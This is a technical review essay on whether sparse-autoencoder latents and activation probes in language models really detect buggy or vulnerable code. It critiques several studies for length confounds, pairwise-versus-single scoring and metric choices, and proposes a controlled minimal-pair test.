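The study reports transfer as a relative shift in F1, which can mislead. A detector that flags everything scores 0.667 on all three datasets, so its shift is zero and it appears to transfer perfectly. A detector that falls from 0.89 to 0.667 drops 25%, although it was much better on the dataset it was trained on. Forests trained on HumanEval start at 0.67, so they barely beat flagging everything even before transfer. Comparing the raw scores on the target dataset with 0.667 is a better guide to transfer.

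### More pairs, weaker detection

The follow-up's readme describes a larger and more varied collection of 2,493 pairs of vulnerable and secure code, covering 25 CWE types and 14 languages. The follow-up uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a dictionary of 16,384 latents trained on vulnerable code at each of eight layers.

Probes could tell one type of weakness from another within the same language very well, with a median AUROC between 0.877 and 0.992. Probes on the last token did no better than guessing at telling vulnerable code from secure code, scoring between 0.447 and 0.538. Averaging over all the tokens raised this to between 0.600 and 0.647. Melo concludes that the model strongly represents what code does but only weakly represents whether it is safe.

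These figures don't refute the Java scores, because vulnerabilities are a narrower target than bugs and AUROC isn't comparable with F1. But the readme also reports a result directly relevant to the ranking rule. Melo computed the average direction from secure to vulnerable code, and in 87% to 88% of pairs the vulnerable version lay further along it than the repaired version. Across all the programs together, though, the same direction had an AUROC of about 0.50.

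Both can be true at once. Suppose that programs score anywhere from 1 to 100 along the direction, depending on what they do, and that a vulnerability adds 0.1:

```
pair 1:     vulnerable   1.1    secure   1.0
pair 2:     vulnerable   2.1    secure   2.0
...
pair 100:   vulnerable 100.1    secure 100.0
```

The vulnerable version scores higher in every pair, yet the AUROC is 0.505 and no cut-off is useful. The difference within pairs is real, but detecting it requires both versions of the code, and an auditor has only one. A ranking based on within-pair differences, like the one in the Java study, can therefore put a latent at the top even though it is useless on a function without its pair.

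Most of the latents that distinguished the two classes were more active on secure code (12,588, against 3,445 that were more active on vulnerable code). Melo explains that this is because vulnerable code is mainly missing something, such as an input check, so latents for defensive code are less active on it. Those latents would also be less active on a function that never needed the check.

### The case for a light detector

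Melo and colleagues raise several of these doubts. They cite a finding that dictionaries trained on randomly initialized models can yield latents about as easy to interpret as those from trained models, and they accept that their own latents may reflect token statistics or the architecture. They also think classifying code only as buggy or safe might overestimate how closely the latents match the concept of a bug. Separating buffer overflows from injection flaws, for instance, would be a stronger test. A different response to the same weakness is to use labels when training the dictionary, as *SAGE* (2026) later did.

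They argue for the approach mostly on practical grounds. Public dictionaries already exist for common models, a random forest trains quickly on a few hundred examples, and the language model needs no changes. A person can also look up each latent by its number and inspect it, which isn't true of the weights in a fine-tuned transformer. They propose using such latents alongside conventional code analysis, not as a replacement for it.

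This approach saves work in training, but checking a new function still requires running the language model and the dictionary. GPT-2 Small is about the same size as GraphCodeBERT, while Gemma 2 2B, which gave better results, is about twenty times larger. A model without a public dictionary would also need one trained, which Melo and colleagues describe as a significant cost.

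## Whether latents respond to the bug or to how the code looks

A repair usually changes more than the fault. In this made-up Java method, the fix prevents a crash when `user` is missing:

```java
// buggy
String label(User user) {
    return user.getName().trim();
}

// fixed
String label(User user) {
    if (user == null) {
        return "";
    }
    return user.getName().trim();
}
```

The fixed version is longer, and it contains an `if`, the word `null` and a second `return`. A latent that responds to any of these can distinguish the two versions without representing the crash. It would misclassify code in an audit, because many short methods are correct without a null check. Variable names and coding style can mislead in the same way when different people wrote the faulty and correct versions. The forests that Melo and colleagues trained on Java functions could have used such cues,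 and so could any latent picked by comparing buggy code with fixed code.

### How far length goes on its own

Eslamloo and Roy (2026), in *RXSynth*, measured how well a detector can perform using length alone. They gathered 170 real pairs of Java methods from four public collections, including Defects4J. Each pair contained a method that threw a runtime exception, such as the null pointer crash above, and its repaired version. Because 170 pairs are too few to train on, they had a language model write 4,275 more modeled on the real ones.

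The task was to compare the two methods in a pair and pick the faulty one, which a random guess gets right half the time. Before interpreting any trained model, Eslamloo and Roy tested a rule that needs no training and always picks the shorter method. The repaired method was longer in 78.8% of the pairs, the same length in 11.8% and shorter in 9.4%, so the rule is right 84.7% of the time if ties are broken at random. CodeBERT and CodeT5, two pretrained code models that they fine-tuned on the synthetic pairs, did worse than the rule.

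They then looked separately at the 36 pairs where the repair did not lengthen the method.

| | All 170 pairs | 36 pairs with no longer repair |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the shorter method | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 70.4% | 54.2% |
| CodeT5, fine-tuned | 74.8% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no training on the task | 81.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.5, no training on the task | 98.2% | 94.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no training on the task | 97.6% | 97.2% |

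The two fine-tuned models perform at about chance on those 36 pairs, so most of their apparent skill probably came from the length of the repair. The larger models still find the faulty method, so the code contains enough information to identify it. They could have memorized some of these bugs, which are public, but GPT-5.5 also scored 96.7% on a sample of the new synthetic pairs.

Eslamloo and Roy also tested detectors on single methods, as an auditor would use them. Seven classifiers trained on the synthetic pairs had AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.61, and a random forest trained on real pairs reached about 0.64. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right about 69% of the time, but they flagged 59% of the repaired methods as faulty. Length is much less useful for judging a single method because methods differ in length for many other reasons. Among the real faulty methods, the median length was 233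 tokens for one type of exception and 689 for another, while a null check adds perhaps a dozen.

In *RXSynth*, a random forest had an AUROC of 0.57 when Eslamloo and Roy removed every training example modeled on a bug in the test set, and 0.83 when they left those examples in. None of the synthetic methods was a copy of a real one. A random split could inflate the results of a study of bug latents in the same way, and a check for duplicated code might not reveal it.

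### Pairs that differ only in the fault

Another approach is to build pairs of programs that differ only in the fault. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, August 2026) does this with dense directions, mainly the average activation on correct programs minus the average on incorrect ones. A new program's score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

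Earlier work by Ribeiro compared a benchmark's reference solution with a model's failed attempt at the same problem. In one problem, the task is to sum the odd numbers at even positions in a list. The bug in the model's attempt is that it steps through the odd positions. But the attempt also uses a loop instead of the reference's one-line expression, different variable names and a different test for oddness. The direction could reflect any of these differences.

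Ribeiro and colleagues therefore made faulty programs by editing the reference solutions. They used 20 mutation operators, each of which makes one small change:

| Operator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Replace an arithmetic operator | `a + b` | `a - b` |
| Replace a comparison | `a == b` | `a != b` |
| Change a constant | `x = 5` | `x = 6` |
| Remove a condition | `if a:` | `if True:` |
| Delete a statement | `x = 1; y = 2` | `y = 2` |
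| Change the returned value | `return x` | `return None` |

They ran each mutant against the benchmark's tests and kept only those that failed. That left 27,928 mutants from BigCodeBench, whose tasks call external Python libraries, and 4,566 from HumanEval, a set of 164 short self-contained problems. They also had a code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, refactor the mutants, and kept a rewrite only if it failed in the same way as the original. This was meant to stop the direction from relying on things like variable names.

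The main test was choosing the correct program from four candidates for the same task, where random guessing is right 25% of the time. The results are averages over Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, OpenCoder-8B and CodeLlama-7B. Each direction was fitted and tested on the same benchmark.

| Correct programs compared with | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Models' failed attempts | 56.7% | 52.8% |
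| Single-fault mutants | 19.6% | 47.6% |
| Mutants and refactored mutants | 19.0% | 48.5% |

The direction fitted on single faults did worse than the one fitted on failed attempts on both benchmarks, and it was useless on BigCodeBench. The model's activations do carry some trace of the mutations, because on mutation pairs that Ribeiro and colleagues had held out, the single-fault direction was right 83.3% of the time on BigCodeBench and 71.6% on HumanEval. Part of the failure on BigCodeBench came from reading the wrong layer, but even at the best layer the single-fault direction got 36.8%, against 61.6% for the one fitted on failed attempts.

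Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a slightly damaged copy is a different skill from judging an independent attempt. They also acknowledge that their mutations may not resemble real mistakes. Few programmers would write `if True:` in place of a real condition, so a direction fitted on such edits may measure how odd the code looks. A model's fluent wrong answer wouldn't look odd, which might explain why the direction scored slightly below chance on BigCodeBench in all four models.

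The mutations didn't remove length as a cue. Deleting a statement, which makes the faulty program shorter, was the most common edit on BigCodeBench, at about 31% of the mutants. On HumanEval the most common edit was changing a constant, which barely affects length, and there the held-out pairs were harder to separate. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the smaller number of HumanEval mutants may explain the difference, but length could also contribute.

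The refactoring test also doesn't rule out that the direction responds to style. Adding the refactored mutants hardly changed any result, which Ribeiro and colleagues take as a sign that the direction doesn't depend on surface features. But they refactored only the faulty programs. Every correct program was still the benchmark's own reference solution, so style could still correlate with correctness. A direction that detected the style of BigCodeBench's reference solutions could do well on the failed attempts, but it couldn't tell mutants from the reference solutions, because both are written in the same style.

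The 56.7% may therefore not measure correctness. It fell to 35.2% when Ribeiro and colleagues fitted the direction on a different benchmark, MBPP+, and to 21.5% when they fitted it on tasks a language model made up.

They didn't test any latents, and they suggest using sparse autoencoders to find out what their directions consist of. Much of the result should still apply to latents, because a latent is also a direction before its threshold is applied. If someone ranks latents by how well they separate programs from their mutants, the top-ranked latents may well be ones that respond to the marks mutation leaves in the code.

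Subtracting averages mixes everything that differs between the two groups, such as missing statements, odd constants and wrong operators, into one direction. A dictionary might split these differences into separate latents, and a researcher could then discard the ones unrelated to the fault. Nobody knows yet whether the remaining latents would work on independent programs.

Results also depend on which token positions the activations come from. In one setup, averaging over all of a program's tokens scored 71% to 77% on BigCodeBench, against 48% to 54% for the last token alone. On HumanEval the last token did better, with 65% to 75% against 50% to 64%. Studying latents at only one position could therefore miss a good latent or overrate a poor one.

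### Does Gemma look for signs of safe code?

A detector could also work by recognizing good code and flagging everything else. Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, argue that Gemma 2 2B does this. They had the model classify 472 C and C++ functions as vulnerable or safe. Half were vulnerable, with faults from nine CWE categories, including buffer errors and use of freed memory.

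They looked at the model's attention heads and compared how concentrated each head's attention was on the two kinds of function:

```
importance = (peak_vulnerable − peak_safe)
             + 0.5 × (spread_safe − spread_vulnerable)
```

Here "peak" is the average of the largest attention weight, and "spread" is the entropy, which is high when attention covers many tokens. All five of the top-ranked heads had negative scores, between −0.41 and −0.49, so their attention was sharper on safe code. Al Atiiq and colleagues call these heads "safety detectors". They say the heads detect things like bounds checks, and the model answers "vulnerable" when it detects none.

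However, the score doesn't measure what a head attends to, and function length could produce the same pattern. A token's attention weights add up to 1, so each weight tends to be smaller in a longer function. If the vulnerable functions were longer, many heads would have negative scores whether or not they respond to bounds checks.

There is some reason to think that the vulnerable functions were longer than the safe ones. Al Atiiq and colleagues count 25,000 to 220,000 active units per layer for vulnerable functions and 5,000 to 15,000 for safe ones. Gemma 2 2B has only 2,304 entries in its activation vector, so these counts are almost certainly totals over all the tokens in a function, and such totals grow with the function's length. The researchers report no control for length.

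The ablation results are a better test, because they show what happens when part of the model is missing. Al Atiiq and colleagues ran them on functions that the intact model had classified correctly. The published percentages fit 83 vulnerable functions and 222 safe ones, which gives these counts:

| Part removed | Vulnerable functions still right, of 83 | Safe functions still right, of 222 |
|---|---|---|
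| Layer 6 | 23 | 210 |
| Layer 10 | 16 | 215 |
| Layer 11 | 5 | 144 |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 42 | 209 |
| Head 2 in layer 0 | 51 | 211 |

Head 2 in layer 0 is one of the five supposed safety detectors. If the model answered "vulnerable" whenever these heads detected no sign of safety, removing one should make it call safe functions vulnerable. Removing this head changed the answer to "vulnerable" for 11 safe functions, but to "safe" for 32 vulnerable ones. The ablation table doesn't include the other four heads.

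The 20 neurons in layer 7 also count against the theory, because Al Atiiq and colleagues chose them for being more active on vulnerable code, and removing them halved detection. The paper describes the model's default answer as "vulnerable" in one passage and as neutral or safe in another. The ablations fit a default of "safe" better, and the starting counts might too. If the 305 functions are all the ones that the model got right, it correctly labeled only 83 of the 236 vulnerable functions but 222 of the 236 safe ones.

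Signs of safe code may still play some role, as they seemed to in Melo's follow-up on Qwen2.5. Al Atiiq and colleagues suggest testing this by adding a harmless but irrelevant bounds check to a vulnerable function, though they did not run the test. If the model then calls the function safe, it was relying on how the check looks.

### Dictionaries of random networks

A clear label for a latent may not even show that the model has learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained dictionaries on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of the same models with random weights. They had a language model describe each sampled latent, then measured how well the description predicted which tokens activated it. The scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially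 among the larger ones.

A random network can do this because its layers mostly preserve the differences between the tokens' starting vectors. Dictionaries trained on the random models had latents that fired on one or a few specific tokens. In the trained model, latents in later layers became less tied to particular tokens, but the scores didn't reflect this.

A latent that fired only on C's `strcpy` could get a good label like "unsafe string copying" even if the network had never been trained. The label would fit the latent's activations perfectly but give an auditor no more information than a text search would. The "None" and formatting tokens linked to the Gemma correctness latents raise the same concern.

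Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomized parts of the dictionary. In one version they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest, and in another they did the same with the encoder weights. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions started at random values and could move only while their cosine similarity with the starting point stayed at 0.8 or higher. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the randomized dictionaries came close to normal ones in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), in detecting concepts with single latents (0.69 against 0.72) and in editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

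These figures overstate how good the random dictionaries are. The score for editing facts comes from the soft-frozen version, while the two fully frozen ones scored only about 0.6. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

The single-latent detection result matters more for bug latents. Korznikov and colleagues attribute it to chance matches among tens of thousands of latents, so a search for a bug latent should find one that detects bugs fairly well even in a partly random dictionary.

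They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features to check which ones a dictionary recovered. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four dictionary designs, including the JumpReLU design used in Gemma Scope, recovered only 7% to 9% of all the features, almost all of them among the most common. Yet the dictionaries explained about 71% of the variance. This fits the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, which implies that a rare kind of bug may have no latent.

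Neither group concludes that dictionaries are useless. Heap and colleagues say they aren't claiming dictionaries of trained models capture nothing extra, and Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs". A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that several interpretability researchers accepted Heap's results but attributed them partly to the automatic labeling method. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) supports the view that the measurements are at fault. Two standard benchmark scores got worse as dictionaries trained, so by those scores an untrained dictionary would be better than a trained one. Another score, based on probes, separated the dictionaries well.

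Trained dictionaries can also clearly outperform random ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), a trained dictionary of about 131,000 latents beat a random one of the same size and sparsity on 16 of 17 comparisons, which involved matching items in areas such as formal mathematics and knowledge graphs. The two tied on C# code. This is a reason to run the random comparison on code instead of assuming the outcome, though a single tie doesn't show that dictionaries are weak on code.

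### A test for a bug latent

None of the studies of bug latents described so far used all of these controls together. A test could start from one small function, such as this one, which adds up every run of `k` neighboring numbers in a list:

```python
def window_sums(xs, k):
    out, i = [], 0
    while i + k <= len(xs):
        out.append(sum(xs[i:i + k]))
        i += 1
    return out
```

Writing `<` instead of `<=` loses the last run. Nothing crashes, but `window_sums([1, 2, 3], 2)` returns `[3]` instead of `[3, 5]`. This is a good minimal pair, but a latent for the symbol `<` would pass it. Two more versions of the loop condition solve that problem:

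| Loop condition | Behavior | Latent for this fault | Latent for `<` | Latent for longer code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `i + k <= len(xs)` | Correct | Silent | Silent | Low |
| `i + k < len(xs) + 1` | Correct | Silent | Fires | High |
| `i + k < len(xs)` | Loses the last run | Fires | Fires | Low |
| `i + k + 1 <= len(xs)` | Loses the last run | Fires | Silent | High |

The longer conditions contain the same `+ 1`, and each comparison symbol appears once in correct code and once in faulty code. A latent for `<` or for length therefore has an AUROC of 0.5 here, as does any weighted count of the words in the condition. A latent can do better only if it responds to how the parts of the condition combine.

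The next step is to rename identifiers in all four versions. Some of the names should be misleading, such as `broken_sums` for a correct function and `checked_sums` for a faulty one, because several of the strongest examples for Claude's code error latent had names that indicated the crash. The step after that is to refactor all four versions, for instance by replacing the `while` loop with a `for` loop, and run tests to confirm that each still behaves as before. If only the faulty versions were refactored, the new style would become a sign of a bug. Adding an irrelevant bounds check to all four would show whether the latent responds to signs of careful coding.

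The same set can be written in Java and C, where the mistake is also possible. One would choose the latent using only the Python programs, then test it on the Java and C ones. Each language has as many faulty programs as correct ones, so a latent that only recognizes the language would not help tell them apart.

The test needs many functions and many kinds of fault, including some where the faulty version is longer than the correct one. The versions of one function aren't independent, so the sample size is the number of functions. With 200 functions, each in one faulty and one correct version, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is roughly 0.03, so a true value of 0.6 would be distinguishable from chance.

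A test of this would calculate the AUROC over all the programs together, not pair by pair. The same programs should also be scored with a length rule, a word count, a dense probe on the same layer, and a search through a partly random dictionary of the same size. If the partly random dictionary yields an equally good "bug latent", the result comes from the search.

Finally, the chosen latent should be tested on real faults with the same threshold, because the single-fault direction for BigCodeBench did well on mutations but failed on model-written programs.

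## A dictionary trained on vulnerability labels, compared with probes

Researchers trained the dictionaries described so far without labels for faulty code and searched them for useful latents afterwards. *SAGE*, an April 2026 paper by Shan, Qian and colleagues, introduces a method of the same name that uses such labels to train a dictionary and a vulnerability classifier together. The paper reports MCC gains of 318% and 319% on two benchmarks. As with the Java forests, a linear probe on the same activations might do as well without a dictionary.

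### A small difference next to a large average

Shan and colleagues begin with a measurement on four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At each layer they computed two vectors and compared their lengths:

```
s     = average activation over all programs
v     = average over vulnerable programs − average over safe programs
ratio = |v| / |s|
```

In the deeper layers, the ratio is below 0.05. Shan and colleagues call this "signal submersion" and argue that the activations contain information about vulnerabilities, but information about what the code does swamps it before the model produces an answer.

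A classifier can subtract s, so a small ratio doesn't make detection hard. Suppose vulnerable programs score about 101 along v and safe ones about 100. The difference is 1% of the average, but if scores vary by 0.1 within each group, a cut-off at 100.5 separates the groups almost perfectly. If scores vary by 20, no cut-off separates them well.

The paper's other measure, a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), takes this spread into account:

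```
SNR = (mean_vulnerable − mean_safe)² / (variance_vulnerable + variance_safe)
```

The means and variances are computed over the programs' positions along v. The SNR peaks in the middle layers and falls in the deep ones. For CodeLlama-7B on the BigVul benchmark, detection worked best at layers 4 to 8 of 32. This is a good reason to read a middle layer, but a plain probe can also read one.

### How the labels shape the latents

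SAGE reads the activation at a program's last token, the only position that can draw on all the code before it. Each layer gets its own JumpReLU dictionary, 16 times as wide as the activation vector, which gives 65,536 latents for CodeLlama-7B. A linear classifier then uses the latents to label the program vulnerable or safe. The language model's own weights stay fixed, and training minimizes a joint loss:

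```
loss = reconstruction error
     + 0.5 × (smoothed count of active latents)
     + 1.0 × (weighted classification loss)
```

The first two terms are those of an ordinary dictionary. The third penalizes wrong verdicts, and its gradient passes back through the classifier into the encoder, so the encoder learns latents that help tell vulnerable programs from safe ones. A SAGE latent that fires on vulnerable code therefore doesn't show that the language model already had a separate concept of vulnerability, because training on the labels pushed the encoder to build one.

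The weights in the third term compensate for vulnerable files being rare. If one training file in five is vulnerable, as in most of PreciseBugs, each vulnerable file gets a weight of 1.6 and each safe one 0.4, so missing a vulnerable file adds four times as much to the term as an equally confident false alarm.

Shan and colleagues report that SAGE raises the SNR on PreciseBugs to 12.7 times its best value in the unmodified CodeLlama-7B. Some increase is expected because the classification loss rewards separation. The multiple is also hard to interpret without the starting value. For example, if the scores in both groups are normally distributed, raising the SNR from 0.01 to 0.127 raises the AUROC only from about 0.54 to 0.64.

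SAGE's dictionaries are also large relative to their training data. SAGE uses one vector per program, so on BigVul the CodeLlama dictionary has 65,536 latents but only 16,296 training vectors, or about four latents per program. Some latents could easily end up representing individual programs, which would make them hard to interpret but wouldn't invalidate the test scores.

### Relative gains and absolute scores

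Shan and colleagues tested SAGE on cleaned versions of three benchmarks. BigVul and PrimeVul contain C and C++ functions, while PreciseBugs contains whole files in several languages. For BigVul and PrimeVul, they removed training functions that closely resembled test functions, and for PreciseBugs they tested on files dated after January 2023. The table shows results for the best SAGE version on each benchmark, with counts calculated from the published precision and recall.

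| Benchmark | Best SAGE version | MCC | Vulnerable items found | False alarms | Best MCC of another method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul (18,864 functions) | CodeLlama-7B | 0.79 | 821 of 1,055 | 180 | 0.67 |
| PrimeVul (24,788 functions) | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.22 | 174 of 549 | 734 | 0.15 |
| PreciseBugs (2,775 files) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.12 | 403 of 579 | 1,215 | 0.03 |

The paper reports the highest MCC on PrimeVul, 0.2375, for the CodeLlama version. But the precision and recall printed beside that figure imply an MCC of about 0.218, which would put the Qwen version first with 0.2245.

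The 318% gain is on PreciseBugs, where SAGE has an MCC of 0.118 and Claude Opus 4.5 has 0.028. SAGE flags 58% of the files there, and 25% of the flagged files are vulnerable, compared with 21% of all files. The 319% gain is on BigVul, where SAGE on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B has an MCC of 0.766 and Claude Opus 4.5 has 0.183. The best SAGE version scores 18% higher on BigVul than the strongest competing model, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B with 0.666.

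The PreciseBugs comparisons also seem to use different test labels. A detector that flags everything has a precision equal to the base rate. One variant of SAGE does this and has a precision of 16.8%, while a rival method that flags nearly everything has 19.5%. The base rate calculated from SAGE's own figures is 20.9%. These differences are small, but the MCCs are also small, so the differences could affect the comparison.

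The PreciseBugs files were also easier to search than files in an audit, where the auditor doesn't know in advance where a bug is. For long files, the researchers gave each detector a 4,096-token window, centered where possible on the known bug or its fix.

### Where the gain comes from

To find out which parts of SAGE matter, Shan and colleagues removed them one at a time. These are the average MCCs over the four models:

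| Detector | BigVul | PrimeVul | PreciseBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.21 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| Linear probe on the activations | 0.40 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Dictionary trained without the classification loss | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Full SAGE | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

On BigVul, the dictionary accounts for more of the gain over the probe than the labels do. But the probe's PreciseBugs scores appear to come from a much smaller test set, so that column isn't a fair comparison.

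The MCC also depends on the cut-off. On PrimeVul, the probes catch 70% to 77% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flag about a quarter of the safe ones, while SAGE catches about 32% and wrongly flags 3%. When safe functions outnumber vulnerable ones by 44 to 1, the MCC strongly favors the stricter detector. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on vulnerable and safe functions, is higher for the probes, at 73% to 75% against 64% to 65% for SAGE.

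An AUROC would show whether SAGE ranks functions better or just uses a higher cut-off. Assuming that the scores of vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions follow normal distributions with equal variance gives a rough estimate. On PrimeVul, the estimate is 0.80 to 0.83 for the probes and 0.83 to 0.84 for SAGE, so most of the difference in MCC could come from the cut-off. On BigVul, it is 0.88 to 0.91 for the probes and about 0.98 for SAGE, so by this estimate SAGE does rank functions better there.

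Even on BigVul, the improvement may not come from sparse, interpretable latents. An encoder followed by a linear classifier is a neural network with one very wide hidden layer, and it can learn patterns that a linear probe can't. The paper's ablations don't include a network of the same width trained on the same activations without the reconstruction and sparsity terms, so they don't show how much the dictionary itself contributes.

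### Larger models and thirteen languages

Shan and colleagues also tested CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder at sizes up to 34 billion parameters. Fine-tuned models improved little with size, and SAGE on a 7B model beat the fine-tuned 34B one. A linear probe on the 34B model would have been a stronger baseline, since at 7B fine-tuning did worse than a linear probe on BigVul and PrimeVul.

Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro all scored well below SAGE. Shan and colleagues attribute this to signal submersion, but they had no access to these models' activations. SAGE had also trained on thousands of labeled examples from each benchmark, while the three models answered from prompts. All three date from late 2025, and newer models have overtaken them. *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, 2026) cites reports from 2026 of language models finding previously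 unknown vulnerabilities in real software by themselves.

The abstract claims robust performance across 13 programming languages. The dataset table lists 13, counting C and C++ as one, but Objective-C has no test files. The Rust, Kotlin and Swift test sets have 12, 6 and 6 files. At the listed ratios, Rust and Kotlin have one vulnerable test file each, so recall for each can only be 0% or 100%. The paper advises readers to treat the smallest sets as qualitative case studies, but concludes that SAGE achieves consistent detection rates across all languages and "learns universal defect features". Its evidence is stronger for languages such as PHP, with 946 test files, and C and C++, with 315.

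### One probe for each type of weakness

*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) used probes without a dictionary on the 3B, 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. Its dataset, SVEN, contains vulnerable programs and their repaired versions, and covers nine CWE types, including SQL injection, path traversal and use of freed memory.

They trained a linear probe for each type, on only 50 to 150 programs, using the activation at the last token. For comparison, they asked the models directly whether the code had the weakness, with a prompt that described the weakness and gave two vulnerable and two secure examples. The table shows the average accuracy over the nine types, where guessing gives 50%.

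| Method | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 51% | 49% | 40% |
| Linear probe, model sees only the code | 66% | 68% | 75% |
| Linear probe, model also sees the examples | 69% | 79% | 82% |
| Same, with activations compressed first | 72% | 76% | 78% |
| Small neural network as the probe | 72% | 77% | 80% |

The 14B model scored below 50% when asked whether code is secure because 27% of its answers were unusable and counted as wrong. Results also varied widely by type of weakness, which the averages don't show. The 32B version called nearly every C program secure, including almost all the vulnerable ones, but it flagged 99% of the SQL injections and correctly called 68% of the repaired versions secure.

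The probes clearly beat the prompts, but the differences between probes are too small to interpret. The accuracies for individual weaknesses all come in steps of 0.1, and the F1 scores are consistent with five vulnerable and five secure programs per weakness. With ten programs per weakness, the 82% accuracy would be 74 correct out of 90, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The main results and the appendix also differ on which probe used compressed activations, so either of the two could be better.

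Later studies support the main finding on more data. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained one probe per model on SVEN's Python programs and tested it on 152 others from different projects. Across five models, the probes were 72% to 77% accurate, compared with 49% to 52% for the models' direct answers. On 147 real vulnerabilities of types not seen in training, the probes scored the vulnerable function above its fix in 61% to 67% of cases. In this second test, the gap between the probes and prompting was narrower when the model reasoned step by step and Wiryadi measured its probability of answering yes.

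Ranking a pair of functions is easier than classifying a single function, as the earlier results on Qwen2.5 showed. Melo and colleagues found the same difference in eight open models on C code. A small neural network classified single functions no better than their linear probes did.

*REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) used a stronger probe that learns which tokens to attend to. The probe scored PrimeVul's vulnerable functions and their benign counterparts one function at a time. With the open model GLM-5.3-Flash, it was 60.0% accurate. Asking the probed models for a verdict was 7.4 to 8.7 points worse. In a validation test on another model, averaging the tokens instead of learning which to attend to was 4.2 points worse.

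The 60% doesn't show that SAGE is better than this probe. Half of REVA's test functions are vulnerable, and the other half are benign versions of the same functions. The SAGE test set has 44 safe functions for every vulnerable one, so most of the safe functions can't be repaired versions of the vulnerable ones. A detector could score well there by recognizing the kind of function that tends to have vulnerabilities. Shan and colleagues report no test on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions.

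### Corrections built from the probes

Yu and colleagues also used the probes to make models write safer code. They computed a correction vector for each weakness in one of four ways. The simplest subtracts the average activation on vulnerable programs from the average on secure ones. The second uses the direction perpendicular to the probe's decision boundary, which is the shortest way to the "secure" side. The third finds that direction in compressed activations, and the fourth trains a small neural network to produce a correction from the current activation.

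The probes check the activation at every token the model writes. The method adds the correction for each weakness whose probe signals danger. The corrections shrink as the output gets longer, because they would otherwise build up and damage the text.

To measure security, Yu and colleagues ran the analysis tool CodeQL on the generated programs. They used HumanEval to measure whether code still worked. These are the results for the 7B model:

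| Correction | Programs with no weakness found | HumanEval problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Difference of averages | 84.0% | 81.4% |
| Probe direction | 84.3% | 82.0% |
| Neural network | 85.7% | 81.2% |
| Probe direction, applied at every token | 81.7% | 77.0% |
| Probe direction, without shrinking | 85.8% | 69.6% |

The abstract reports that the method improves security by 8.9% "while simultaneously" improving HumanEval by 2.1%. These gains are in percentage points and come from different corrections. The neural network gained 8.9 points in security and 1.3 on HumanEval. The probe direction gained 7.5 points in security and 2.1 on HumanEval, which amounts to three or four problems.

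The gains were much smaller on the other models. The best correction raised security from 83.8% to 85.0% on the 3B model and from 87.8% to 88.5% on the 14B model. Yu and colleagues also applied corrections from the coding models to general Qwen2.5 models of the same size. Security rose by 2.7 points at 3B and by 0.3 at 7B, but fell by 5.4 at 14B. They didn't test random corrections of the same strength, so it is unclear how much of the effect depends on the direction the probes found.

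In one failed version, Yu and colleagues found a direction in compressed activations and converted it back with the standard reverse formula. The share of secure programs fell to 6.3%, and the HumanEval score to 19.8%. They take this as a sign that the activation space is "elaborate". A simpler explanation is that the formula adds back the average activation, which is right for a data point but wrong for a direction. If the average is 20 or more times as long as the difference between vulnerable and safe code, as in SAGE's measurements, it would swamp the correction. A second version, in which the averages cancel, worked about as well as the other corrections.

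### Latents against probes in general

Kantamneni and colleagues made the broadest direct comparison, on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, including detecting ungrammatical sentences and text written by a chatbot. Most tests used Gemma 2 9B with public dictionaries from Gemma Scope.

For each task, they took the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a linear classifier on them. This avoids the flaw in the Java study's ranking, which scored latents higher for any change. They compared the classifier with five ordinary methods trained on the raw activations, including a linear probe and a small neural network.

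They then imitated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. If latents are useful, adding them to the options should raise the final test score. With plenty of balanced data, the latents did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them slightly lowered the average test score.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected latents to help more when data is poor, because a classifier that starts from meaningful concepts should need fewer examples and be harder to mislead. They tried as few as two training examples, classes as unbalanced as 5% to 95%, and up to half the labels flipped at random. Latents had no consistent advantage in any of these conditions.

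Latents also did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One latent identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 after the sentences were translated into French. The latent didn't fire on the French phrase. A latent that detects a bug in Python could similarly miss it in Java.

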